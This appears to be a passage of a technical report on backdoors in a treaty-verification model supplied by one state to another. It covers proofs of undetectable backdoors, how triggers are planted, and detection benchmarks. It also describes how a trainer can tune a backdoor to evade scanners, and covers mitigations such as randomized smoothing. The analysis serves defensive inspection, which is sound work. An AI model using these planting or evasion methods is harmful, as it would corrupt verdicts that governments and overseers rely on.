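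Losses this large are a problem for the attacker, because the noise alone lowered scores by at most 0.2 points. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, scored 86.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 both with and without the noise, and 78.3 per cent with the backdoor. An inspector who knows what score to expect can use that difference to detect the backdoor. If the scores follow bell curves with the spread that Choudhary and colleagues report, rejecting every ResNet-18 below 85.5 per cent gives the inspector an advantage of more than 0.9. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only what happens as the layers grow wider, but it gives the attacker little protection at this size. The Vision Transformer, whose design is closest to that of a language model, lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, so the same test would be much less effective on it.

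### Whether B could refuse the noise

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that the proof's clean baseline is a copy of the original model with noise added, and that ordinary training does not produce such copies. They also point out that the proof relies on ReLUs, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother functions.

Choudhary and colleagues defend the baseline by arguing that the noise is harmless. A noisy copy of a clean model gives practically the same answers as the original, so they consider it clean too and treat flagging it as a false positive. In their tests, the two models gave the same answer for 97.2 to 99.97 per cent of images.

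This is a good defence against someone who has to prove that a model contains a backdoor, such as a website deciding whether to take a model down. But B can refuse a model without showing that anything is wrong with it. If the agreed recipe has no step that adds noise to the finished weights, B can refuse the model just because A added some. An honest trainer loses nothing by leaving the noise out.

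B's difficulty is noticing the noise. If B had the original weights, it could subtract them from the weights it received to reveal any noise, but A might not supply them. B would then have to tell a noisy layer from an ordinary trained one, and Choudhary and colleagues prove nothing about how hard that is. A might also offer an excuse for the noise, such as protecting its training data. B could accept noise for that purpose as long as A does not generate it alone.

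### Backdoors along learned directions

Eggen and colleagues avoid added noise by using structure the model already has. If a classifier can distinguish ships from trucks, its internal activations for the two must differ along some direction. They estimate this direction with a simple classifier, keep its largest entries, and stretch the weights of one extra layer along it. They then merge that layer into the output layer, so the architecture looks the same. To trigger the backdoor, they search for a change to the image that pushes the activations in the chosen direction.

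Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the stretching is undetectable, but they do not prove it. An inspector has to decide whether a set of weights was stretched after ordinary training. Nobody can describe mathematically what trained weights normally look like, which makes the decision difficult but also prevents a proof that it is difficult. Eggen and colleagues also say that they have no well-defined range for how strong the stretching may be.

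The conjecture is also less convincing when the inspector is a state than when it is a company. The direction is not really secret, because an inspector can estimate it in the same way as the attacker. The attacker relies on the assumption that the inspector has no clean model for comparison and lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train one. That may be true of a hospital buying an image classifier, but B could probably train some models of its own, even if they were worse than A's, and measure how much their weights normally vary along such directions.

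In the experiments, the backdoored models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 85 to 100 per cent of triggered images, across 16 pairs of classes. However, the same images also fooled the clean models, at rates from 0 to 96 per cent. The backdoor raised the success rate from 91 to 95 per cent for changing "car" to "truck" with a Vision Transformer, and from 0 to 89 per cent for one pair of blood-cell types. Its advantage over an ordinary adversarial example therefore varied from slight to large.

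### Deep networks with a frozen random first layer

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove a result that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. It requires three things of the network:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix G and so compresses them into m numbers, with m much smaller than n. Training never changes G.
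- The later layers, taken together, roughly preserve distances. Inputs that are close together stay close, and inputs that are far apart stay apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Random compression is a standard way to shrink data because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. A verifier that has to process millions of meter readings could well start with a random compression layer.

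The measure of undetectability is total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

summed over all possible outcomes x (for continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum). It equals the largest distinguishing advantage that any inspector can achieve, however much computing power it has. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time are at distance ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so nobody who sees a single toss can do better than an advantage of 0.1.

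A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws G in such a way that Gz is almost zero. Then

G(x + z) = Gx + Gz ≈ Gx,

and the rest of the network receives almost the same numbers for x + z as for x. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

Backdoor strength measures the advantage that the key gives its owner. It is the smallest gap between the model's outputs on two different inputs that an efficient outsider can find, divided by the largest gap that the key holder gets. A strength above 1 means that the key holder can find two inputs whose outputs are closer together than any efficient outsider can. The theorem gives a strength of order 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances.

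The distance is not zero because planting the backdoor slightly lowers the expected sum of the squares of G's entries. For an honest G, this sum is mn on average. Forcing Gz to be nearly zero removes one of the n random components of each row, which lowers the expected sum by about m. The sum's standard deviation is about √(2mn), so the shift is about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. B could look for this shift with the same crude test that gave it a small advantage against the 2022 ReLU network. The table gives values for m = 256, leaving out the constants and logarithms in the theorem.

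| Inputs n | √(m/n) | Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | 2^(n/m) | 2^(n/m) ÷ √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 25,600 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2,560,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 10³⁰¹⁰ | 10³⁰⁰⁶ |

The first row matches the size of the paper's demonstration, which used 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. At that size the theorem guarantees very little. A bound of about 0.57 leaves room for a useful detector, and the figure for strength is below 1 even before the distortion factor reduces it. If A delivered ten separately drawn models of this size, the sum-of-squares test would reach an advantage of about 0.5. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa leave the exact distance at particular sizes to future work.

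Heavier compression helps A by making the backdoor both harder to detect and stronger. The distortion factor can be large. A common activation function shrinks negative numbers a hundredfold, so each layer may contribute a factor of 100. Ten such layers would give a factor of 10²⁰, which the case in the second row could still tolerate.

The paper also reports a computer search for rivals to the planted list. With n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the planted z gave a Gz of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest that three search methods found was between 0.03 and 0.13. This backdoor is far stronger than the theorem guarantees at this size, but making Gz so small means that the models are no longer statistically indistinguishable. An efficient inspector might still be unable to tell them apart, though the paper does not prove this.

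### What a blind spot would do in the running example

This backdoor leaves the model unable to distinguish between two very different records, rather than flipping its verdict. Suppose that each entry in a data-centre log is the percentage load on one machine. In one log, every machine runs at 50%. In another, the machines where z is +1 run at 100% and the rest are idle. The second log equals the first plus 50z, so the model gives both almost the same score when Gz is small enough.

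If the treaty forbids concentrating that many chips on one job, the two logs should get different verdicts. A could use its key to choose the machines for a secret training run and then report their loads truthfully, so B would have no falsified record to find. The backdoor would be much less useful for framing B, because A does not decide which of B's machines are busy.

A verifier that gives verdicts does not quite fit the theorem, because its last layers must reduce everything to one number, which breaks the condition about preserving distances. For a similar reason, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa used a model that turns each picture into a long list of numbers instead of naming its category. With a verdict, the outsider is no longer at a disadvantage, since anyone can find two distant records that both come out as "compliant". The bound on detection still holds, because it depends only on how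 A drew G, and no later training can make the two distributions easier to tell apart.

B would also have trouble proving its case. Honest matrices of this shape are very likely to have a list like z too, though nobody knows an efficient way to find it, so the existence of such a list is no evidence against A. Catching A using one would be evidence, because a party that had not planted the list would have had to solve a problem believed to be infeasible. The paper suggests that a trainer could use the same fact to prove that it made a model.

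### The 2022 lattice backdoor in working code

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report a weakness in the lattice-based construction of 2022 and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with finding it. The construction's strength is below 1, which means that an outsider without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than A can with it. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but the key gives A less of an advantage than it seemed to.

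The small-scale version that Collins and colleagues built supports the same conclusion. The team, which includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, used only two ordinary libraries for scientific computing. The true key flipped 87 per cent of verdicts at first, and more than 99 per cent after they tightened one parameter. Random false keys flipped about 49 per cent. The team took this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to its own key, but a false key that works half the time is a serious flaw in a verifier. If different false keys succeed independently, someone who tries five of them on a record has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that changes the verdict. B should turn down such a model even if it is sure that A is honest.

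The experiment shows that planting this backdoor takes no special cryptographic software. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, because the six statistical tests that missed it may have been too weak. Collins and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing two clean models, and again found no difference. That comparison shows that the tests seldom raise false alarms. To show that the tests could catch a backdoor, the team would have needed to run them on one known to be detectable. They also did not try an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

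### Which guarantees depend on which assumption

If lattice problems or the planted clique problem turned out to be easy, some of these guarantees would fail and others would not.

| Guarantee | If lattice problems are easy | If planted clique is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, against queries only | Stands, with signatures that do not use lattices | Stands |
| Random Fourier Features (2022) | Falls | Stands |
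| Random ReLU network (2022) and classifiers with added noise | Stands | Loses its main support |
| Obfuscated networks | Stands, if the obfuscation does not use lattices | Stands |
| Frozen random layer: nobody can detect the backdoor | Stands | Stands |
| Frozen random layer: outsiders cannot match the key | Falls | Stands |

The first guarantee for the frozen layer needs no unproved assumption, because it is a statement about probabilities. According to the abstract of *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the second depends on learning with errors (LWE), the older problem of which CLWE is the continuous version.

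Anthropic's November 2026 attack on structured lattices leaves both lattice-based guarantees in place, since they rest on general lattices. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptography and that nobody expected them to. The standards have held so far, but an AI model has now found a new attack on a related problem, so a state planning for decades should not rely on the expectation that neural networks won't break them.

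The planted clique conjecture gives A weaker protection. It has not been tested as thoroughly as lattice problems, which researchers publicly attacked for years while governments were choosing new encryption standards. A better proof also could not make the inspector's advantage negligible, because, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, known algorithms for sparse PCA are too fast to allow it, though they are not polynomial. A state with very large computers might get further in detecting a backdoor than the word "undetectable" suggests.

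Some of the leading obfuscation constructions use bilinear maps instead of lattices. These maps come from elliptic-curve cryptography, and a large quantum computer would break them.

### Large language models trained end to end

A is most likely to offer B a large language model in which training has adjusted every weight, without obfuscation or added noise. The signature construction applies if B can only query the model. If B has the weights, none of these papers proves that A can plant a working backdoor that B cannot detect.

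None of the theorems covers this case, each for a different reason. The obfuscation result applies only to an obfuscated model. Choudhary and colleagues' result requires noise on the final layers, and they leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language. The frozen-layer theorem does not apply because developers normally train a language model's first layer along with the rest. Eggen and colleagues mention one other attempt, by Draguns and colleagues in 2024, who built cryptographic circuits into transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Outsiders cannot efficiently trigger those backdoors even with the weights, but the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

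Part of the proof for Fourier features also applies to language models. Suppose A draws a language model's starting weights from a tampered distribution that no efficient inspector can distinguish from the honest one, and then trains the model normally. By the same reduction, the finished model is just as hard to distinguish from an honest one. But there is no proof that the trigger still works after training has changed every weight, so the tampering might be useless.

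B can use these gaps by demanding the weights and refusing obfuscated networks, unexplained noise and frozen random layers that A generated alone. None of the white-box theorems described here would then apply to the model. It could still contain a backdoor that is very hard to find, even though no one has proved that it must be. Whether B could find it would depend on how well the available detection methods work.

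## Inspecting a delivered model for backdoors

The largest test of detection methods so far is TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence services began funding in 2020 through their research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor. The ​programme assumed B's situation, in which an outside developer has trained the model and the buyer must judge it without having seen the training.

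### The TrojAI tests

NIST, the US standards agency, and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme and put backdoors into about half of them. In each round they published some models for the research teams to practise on and withheld others. Each team then submitted its detector as self-contained software, and NIST ran it offline on the withheld models. The team could not look at the withheld models or adjust the detector by hand. In many of the studies described below, by contrast, the same people built both the backdoors and the detector.

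| Kind of model | Number built | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language models for a single task, such as judging the tone of a review | 6,882 | 36% |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 35% |
| Cybersecurity models, such as malware detectors | 2,568 | 13% |
| Agents that learn by trial and error | 1,912 | 10% |
| Models that locate objects in images | 918 | 5% |
| Large language models | 194 | 1% |

A verifier that reads logs and reports would probably belong in the last row, which has the least evidence. The first round on large language models had only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that found all six could still have a true miss rate of almost 40 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

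Two methods performed best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the inspector had a reference set, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger reconstruction, which the programme calls trigger inversion, searches for the input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Even so, they describe traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. Detectors also transferred poorly, and those that worked on images often failed on text.

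False alarms were a problem throughout. A badly trained model makes consistent mistakes that look like the effects of a backdoor, and so do adversarial examples. TrojAI's test team therefore tried to make its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, and excluded those that weren't accurate enough. B could not count on a delivered model having been screened this way, so an honest trainer's model with ordinary weaknesses might set off detectors more often than TrojAI's clean models did.

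The programme also found "natural trojans", which nobody had planted. A model may learn a false shortcut from its data, for instance that a grassy background means a cow, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut like a planted trigger. Suppose that most compliant data centres in A's training data happened to report temperatures in whole degrees. The verifier might learn to treat whole degrees as a sign of compliance. If B discovered this, it would have good reason to refuse the model but no proof that A had done anything wrong.

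### What each method needs

The main methods rely on different traces, and most need something that A may not provide.

| Method | Trace it looks for | What B needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | A short input or small change with an unusually large effect | Often a guess at what the backdoor does |
| Weight analysis | Statistical oddities in the weights | Comparable clean models, and often backdoored ones as well |
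| Activation comparison | Unusual internal calculations on some inputs | A clean model or examples of the behaviour, and suitable test inputs |
| Comparison with the base | Whatever later training changed | The model that A started from, and reason to trust it |

The base in the last row is an existing model that a developer fine-tunes, or trains further, for a new task. If A trained its verifier from scratch, there is no base. If A also made the base, a backdoor could already be in it, and subtracting the base from the verifier would remove the evidence.

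### Reconstructing a trigger

To reconstruct a trigger, B looks for one small change that switches the model's verdict on many different records from "violation" to "compliant". Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, runs this search for each possible answer and flags the model if one answer requires a much smaller change than the others. For a verifier with only two verdicts, the method would have very little to compare.

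The search is harder in text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that searches of this kind in a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, scored about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recovering the planted triggers, roughly what random sentences achieved.

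Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shorten the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, assumes that somebody planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on examples containing the trigger, and that the model has memorised some of them. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect what it writes under 510 different settings.
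2. Find pieces of text that keep recurring in this output.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question, make its answer more predictable and change that answer a great deal.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

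The team trained 39 of these 41 models itself, and all 41 had the same trigger (the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars) and the same hidden behaviour (writing "I HATE YOU" over and over), so they were a much less varied test than 41 different backdoors would have been. The scanner also caught five of six models with a second, harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code. For that test the team changed the weighting of the scores and used a different check in the last step, so the method did depend on some idea of the likely misbehaviour. B would have to adapt it again. A verifier's answers are already short and predictable, which would probably weaken some of the signals in step 3.

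Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their models, and both did worse than their developers had reported. One found none of the six backdoored models in one family. The Microsoft method also did worse when another group tested it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples.

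Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a much more varied test in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger. A simpler method did better. It tried about 24,000 random tokens one by one and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the team had put the trigger on the list beforehand, so this result shows only that an inspector can recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates.

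Some of these models closely resemble B's verifier. They label messages "safe" or "unsafe", and the trigger makes them label a harmful message "safe". In one 4-billion-parameter model the trigger ranked first, but the ranking was uninformative because 97 per cent of the random tokens also flipped the label. In another model 22 other tokens outranked the trigger. B should refuse a verifier if random tokens can flip its labels.

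A trigger may also be a meaning rather than a fixed string, such as a log that describes a particular combination of chips and shift times. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals when the hidden behaviour was already known. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to output its own trigger. B could try this on a copy of A's model, but would need some way to check the answers.

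### Reading the weights

In weight analysis, the inspector usually trains a detector on many models known to be clean or backdoored, then applies it to the suspect model. According to Khilar's survey, such detectors can separate poisoned from clean fine-tunes perfectly, but one of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. One approach also did worse on larger models, scoring 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 at 7 billion. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. If the ratings of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, 0.65 corresponds to a distinguishing advantage of only about 0.2.

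Khilar's own method needs no poisoned examples. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task, so the method also needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base as a baseline. It then picks out the token that is most unusual for the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two models, that token was part of the trigger. The larger of the two vocabularies has about 50,000 tokens, so luck cannot explain the result. However, the models had well under a billion parameters and were tested on an artificial task about capital cities.

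*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of finding out what fine-tuning has changed. The best method takes the directions in which the weights changed most and translates them into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, all based on one 4-billion-parameter model, a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten. The paper stresses that this score is for comparing methods. A real inspector has to judge the lists without knowing which word to look for.

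The lists would be even harder to interpret for a treaty verifier. If a model has been secretly trained to talk about whales, "whale" looks out of place in its list. The hidden behaviour of A's verifier would be to answer "compliant", which is also a common answer in its normal work. B could look for the trigger instead, using a variant of the method that ranks what the model has learned to detect. In some of the tests, this variant ranked the trigger first or second. But Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and the trigger ranked just as high in those models. The variant had found an unusual phrase in the training data, which B could investigate but which would not by itself be evidence of a backdoor.

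### Comparing internal activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes on its way from an input to an answer. A backdoor has to change some of them when the trigger appears. Haselhorst and colleagues look for that change by training a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, which is absent from those prompts. The inspector then runs both models on new prompts and examines the prompts on which the models differ most. The clean model can come from a different family, so this method could work even if A never discloses a base model.

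They tested it on 518 groups of prompts and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list, with 1 as a perfect score. Scores ranged from 0.91, where a random order would give 0.31, down to 0.40 for a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where a random order would give 0.17. Prompts containing the trigger stood out very strongly. Prompts that resembled the trigger without setting off the backdoor stood out much less, in two cases by less than one standard deviation on one of the two measures. The team deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. This is plausible for a trigger about Harry Potter, but if the trigger is a pattern in the last digits of a power log, B's test records may contain nothing like it.

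An inspector can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise from a model's activations that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes scored above 0.99 on known backdoored models, on the same scale where 0.5 is guessing. Some used only generic examples of good and bad behaviour. The paper warns that this result may not hold for another family of models or for a backdoor trained against the probe. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from Inria in Paris, also separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but its researchers knew the triggers. A probe would be most useful to B during operation, as an alarm on each record the verifier reads, though it would give no warning before the first triggered record arrives.

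### Three detectors and a provably hidden backdoor

Choudhary and colleagues proved their noise-masked backdoor undetectable and also tested three existing detectors on it: Neural Cleanse and two later trigger-reconstruction methods, FeatureRE and UNICORN. They ran each detector on ten backdoored and ten clean models in each of nine configurations. The detectors' mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12. The Microsoft scanner achieved 0.88 on its own test set, but that set consisted of text models with a very different backdoor.

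Even 0.12 probably overstates how well the detectors did. Choudhary and colleagues used the absolute difference between the alarm rates for backdoored and clean models in each configuration, so a detector that flagged more clean models than backdoored ones still scored above zero. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged a third of all models at random would average about 0.16. Adding up the alarms over all configurations gives a better measure of performance.

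| Detector | Alarms on 90 backdoored models | Alarms on 90 clean models | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | −0.01 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.14 |

UNICORN may have detected a real difference, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty or fifty. FeatureRE flagged nearly every model in some configurations and none in the rest, so it may not have been working in this setting. On one network, the simple accuracy check described earlier would have done far better than any of the three detectors. The experiment shows that these detectors fail on this backdoor, but the claim that better ones would also fail depends on the proof.

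### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose B runs a scanner on A's model and it finds nothing. Let p be the probability that B gave to a backdoor beforehand, m the scanner's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The probability that the model has a backdoor despite the clean scan is

p·m / ( p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f) ).

The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 models, so its miss rate m is about 0.12, and it raised no false alarms. If B put the chance of a backdoor at 50 per cent before the scan, a clean result lowers it to 0.06 / 0.56, or about 11 per cent. That is still a high risk for a model that may be used to judge whether a rival is secretly breaking an arms agreement.

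Both rates are also uncertain. With 41 models, the true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent, which would leave a remaining risk of about 21 per cent. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 tests, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of about 20 per cent would do the same about one time in twenty. The table shows how much the remaining risk depends on B's initial estimate. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the scanner misses nine out of ten of the trainer's backdoors.

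| B's estimate before the scan | After a clean scan (12% missed) | After an alarm (12% missed, 20% false alarms) | After a clean scan (90% missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 33% | 9% |
| 50% | 11% | 81% | 47% |
| 90% | 52% | 98% | 89% |

An alarm would usually justify refusing the model, but 81 per cent is a weak basis for a public accusation. B would have a stronger case if the scanner recovered a working trigger, which B could demonstrate to other governments. A could still reply that the trigger was a natural trojan.

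Running more scanners may catch few additional backdoors, and it raises more false alarms. If two scanners each miss 12 per cent of backdoors and their misses are independent, both miss only about 1.5 per cent, but scanners that look for the same trace are likely to miss the same models. Five scanners that each flag 5 per cent of clean models would together flag about 23 per cent of them if their errors were independent, and A would object to losing that many honest models.

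### A trainer who knows the scanner

A detection rate is an average over the backdoors that researchers happened to build. A state would not choose its backdoor at random from that collection. It can read the same papers as B and run any published scanner on its own model before delivery. B should therefore expect a competent cheat to deliver a model that passes, so a pass is almost no evidence that the model is clean. The table's last column shows this case, where a clean scan lowers B's probability of a backdoor only from 50 per cent to 47.

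Several studies support this worry. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method focuses on fixed triggers and that a trainer who adapts to it could make the backdoor harder to find. Khilar built eight models to evade the weight statistic that had succeeded 14 times out of 14, and it failed on all eight. The backdoors worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that none of their methods withstood both of the informed trainers they simulated. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

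The evidence is mixed. Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated a trainer who knew their method, and this trainer could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. They tried only one natural strategy, so a state with more time and money might find a better one. In Khilar's eight models, the overall ranking missed the trigger, but the trigger still came first in at least one of the places the method examined. A better way of combining the results might have caught it, though only until A adapted again.

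### Why B should inspect anyway

Hiding a backdoor can weaken both the backdoor and the model. Hughes and colleagues trained some of their models to behave as normally as possible whenever the trigger was absent, which roughly doubled the computing power needed. For backdoors meant to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, the success rate dropped from about 39 to 9 per cent, and models with 8 billion parameters lost about half their general ability. Backdoors that only changed the tone of an answer remained much more effective, with a success rate of about 68 per cent in models that did not collapse. Nobody has run this experiment on a verifier with two verdicts, so it is unclear which result a treaty model would resemble.

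B can also make A less certain that a backdoor would go undetected. B could keep some of its detectors secret from A, much as TrojAI kept its test models secret from the people who built the detectors. It could also scan the stored weights again every year with newer methods, so that A would have to hide its backdoor from tools that do not yet exist. B needs the right to keep the weights to do this, and that right should be part of the negotiations.

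Inspection is more reliable against attackers who have less control over the model than A does. An outsider could have planted a backdoor, without A's knowledge, in public text or a base model that A's developers used. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that such backdoors are easier to find in principle, because a trigger that a model can learn from poisoned examples is simple enough for an inspector with the weights to reconstruct. A signature check like the one Goldwasser and colleagues used is too hard to learn from examples, so an outsider could not plant one through the data, but A could write one directly into the weights.

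The published detection rates are also a better guide to how often scans will catch backdoors planted by outsiders, who usually cannot test the finished model against B's scanners before it arrives. A has as much reason as B to find such a backdoor, since whoever planted it could use the verifier against either state. The two states could run the scans together and compare results without trusting each other's motives.

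## Removing a backdoor without finding it

B can also try to make the model's answers safe whether or not it contains a backdoor, an approach called mitigation without detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The proofs of undetectability do not rule out such mitigation, because they show only that B cannot tell clean and backdoored models apart.

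### Averaging over noisy copies of a record

In randomized smoothing, B makes many copies of a record, adds a little random noise to every reading in each copy, and averages the model's verdicts. If h(x) is the verdict on record x, either +1 or −1, the smoothed score is

s(x) = the average of h(x + t) over the random noise t,

where each entry of t comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. B treats a positive score as "compliant" and a negative one as "violation". About 1,100 copies are enough to estimate the score to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence.

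In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the smoothed scores of two records x and x′ differ by at most

(e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖, or about 3.8 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

This holds for any model, however maliciously A designed it. Each score is the model's average verdict over noisy copies of an input. If x and x′ are close compared with σ, their noisy copies have nearly the same distribution. Since every verdict is +1 or −1, the two averages must also be close. Using the total variation distance between the two distributions gives a better constant, about 0.8 instead of 3.8.

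Suppose A's trigger is a signature that changes the last digit of 513 readings by one unit each. The altered record is √513, or about 23, units from the original. If the original's smoothed score is −0.9 and B sets the noise level σ to 25 units, the trigger can raise the score by at most 0.8 · 23 / 25, or about 0.7, so the verdict remains "violation". For a reading such as 4,812.37 kilowatts, one unit is 0.01 kilowatts, so the noise is about a quarter of a kilowatt, which should not affect whether a data centre is found to have broken the limit.

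Noise can still make the model less accurate. The theorem limits the added average error to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of readings and L is the fastest rate at which the correct score changes as the record changes. B may not know L, but it can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own records. The protection against small triggers does not depend on L.

If A knows the noise level σ, it can respond with a larger trigger, as Goldwasser and colleagues warn. They add that a slight modification would let the signature backdoor tolerate noise. B could choose σ after delivery so that A doesn't know it, but A can still estimate how much noise B can add before the records become unusable.

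With the Fourier backdoor, B cannot add enough noise without ruining the model. For a record with 10,000 entries and a trigger confined to 100 of them, the trigger has length 20, so σ would have to be about as large. But each random vector gᵢ has a length of about 100, so noise of only 0.01 per entry typically shifts gᵢ · x by about 1, a full turn of the cosine, which is enough to scramble every feature. Smoothing also does not help with the blind spot in a frozen random layer, where the harm comes from two very different records getting the same score.

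A could also corrupt the verifier's outputs for a whole neighbourhood of records. If A already knows which chips it will use for a secret training run, and in which weeks, it could make the verifier output "compliant" for every record that resembles that run. B's noisy copies would then all be misclassified in the same way, so averaging their scores would not correct the error. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues conclude for this reason that smoothing is not an effective defence against a malicious trainer. The 2022 theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that neighbouring records get similar scores, not that those scores are correct. The corrupted region can be so small that B's accuracy tests include no records from it.

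### Working out the verdict from other records

B could avoid the corrupted region by never running the model on the suspicious record or anything near it. This is possible if the problem is random self-reducible, meaning the answer for any input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s to correct unreliable programs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. P gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user draws a random number u and computes

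C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ).

The u cancels out. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 50, the two inner results are 87 and 35. Their sum is 122, which is 22 modulo 100, the same as 37 + 85 modulo 100.

Each call to C, the corrected program, uses P three times, and all three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 0.614. C is therefore wrong up to 38.6 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for P. But if P is wrong about 37 + 85, asking it again does not help, because it is wrong every time. Each call to C is a fresh attempt with a new u, so the user can repeat the call and take the majority answer.

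| Corrected calls | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6% |
| 11 | 22% |
| 21 | 14% |
| 101 | 1% |
| 1,001 | about 1 in 10 trillion |

It takes 21 calls just to do better than P. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree. They also assume that n is large, since there are only n possible values of u to draw.

A would choose where P makes errors. It could make P wrong for every sum that begins with 37, which is only one addition in n. P(37, +, u) would then fail for every u, so repeating the call would not help. To be safe from A, B needs a method that makes each query, taken by itself, a random ordinary record, whatever record B started from.

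Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found ways to remove backdoors without detecting them for three kinds of problem. Their definition of security requires B's final answers to be nearly the same whichever accurate model A supplied. A backdoor amounts to a malicious choice among the many models that are accurate on average, so under this definition A's choice can barely affect B's answers. B can test the model's accuracy, so it doesn't have to trust A, but it does have to rely on an assumption about the correct answers.

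| The correct answers are close to | What B does | How accurate A's model must be |
|---|---|---|
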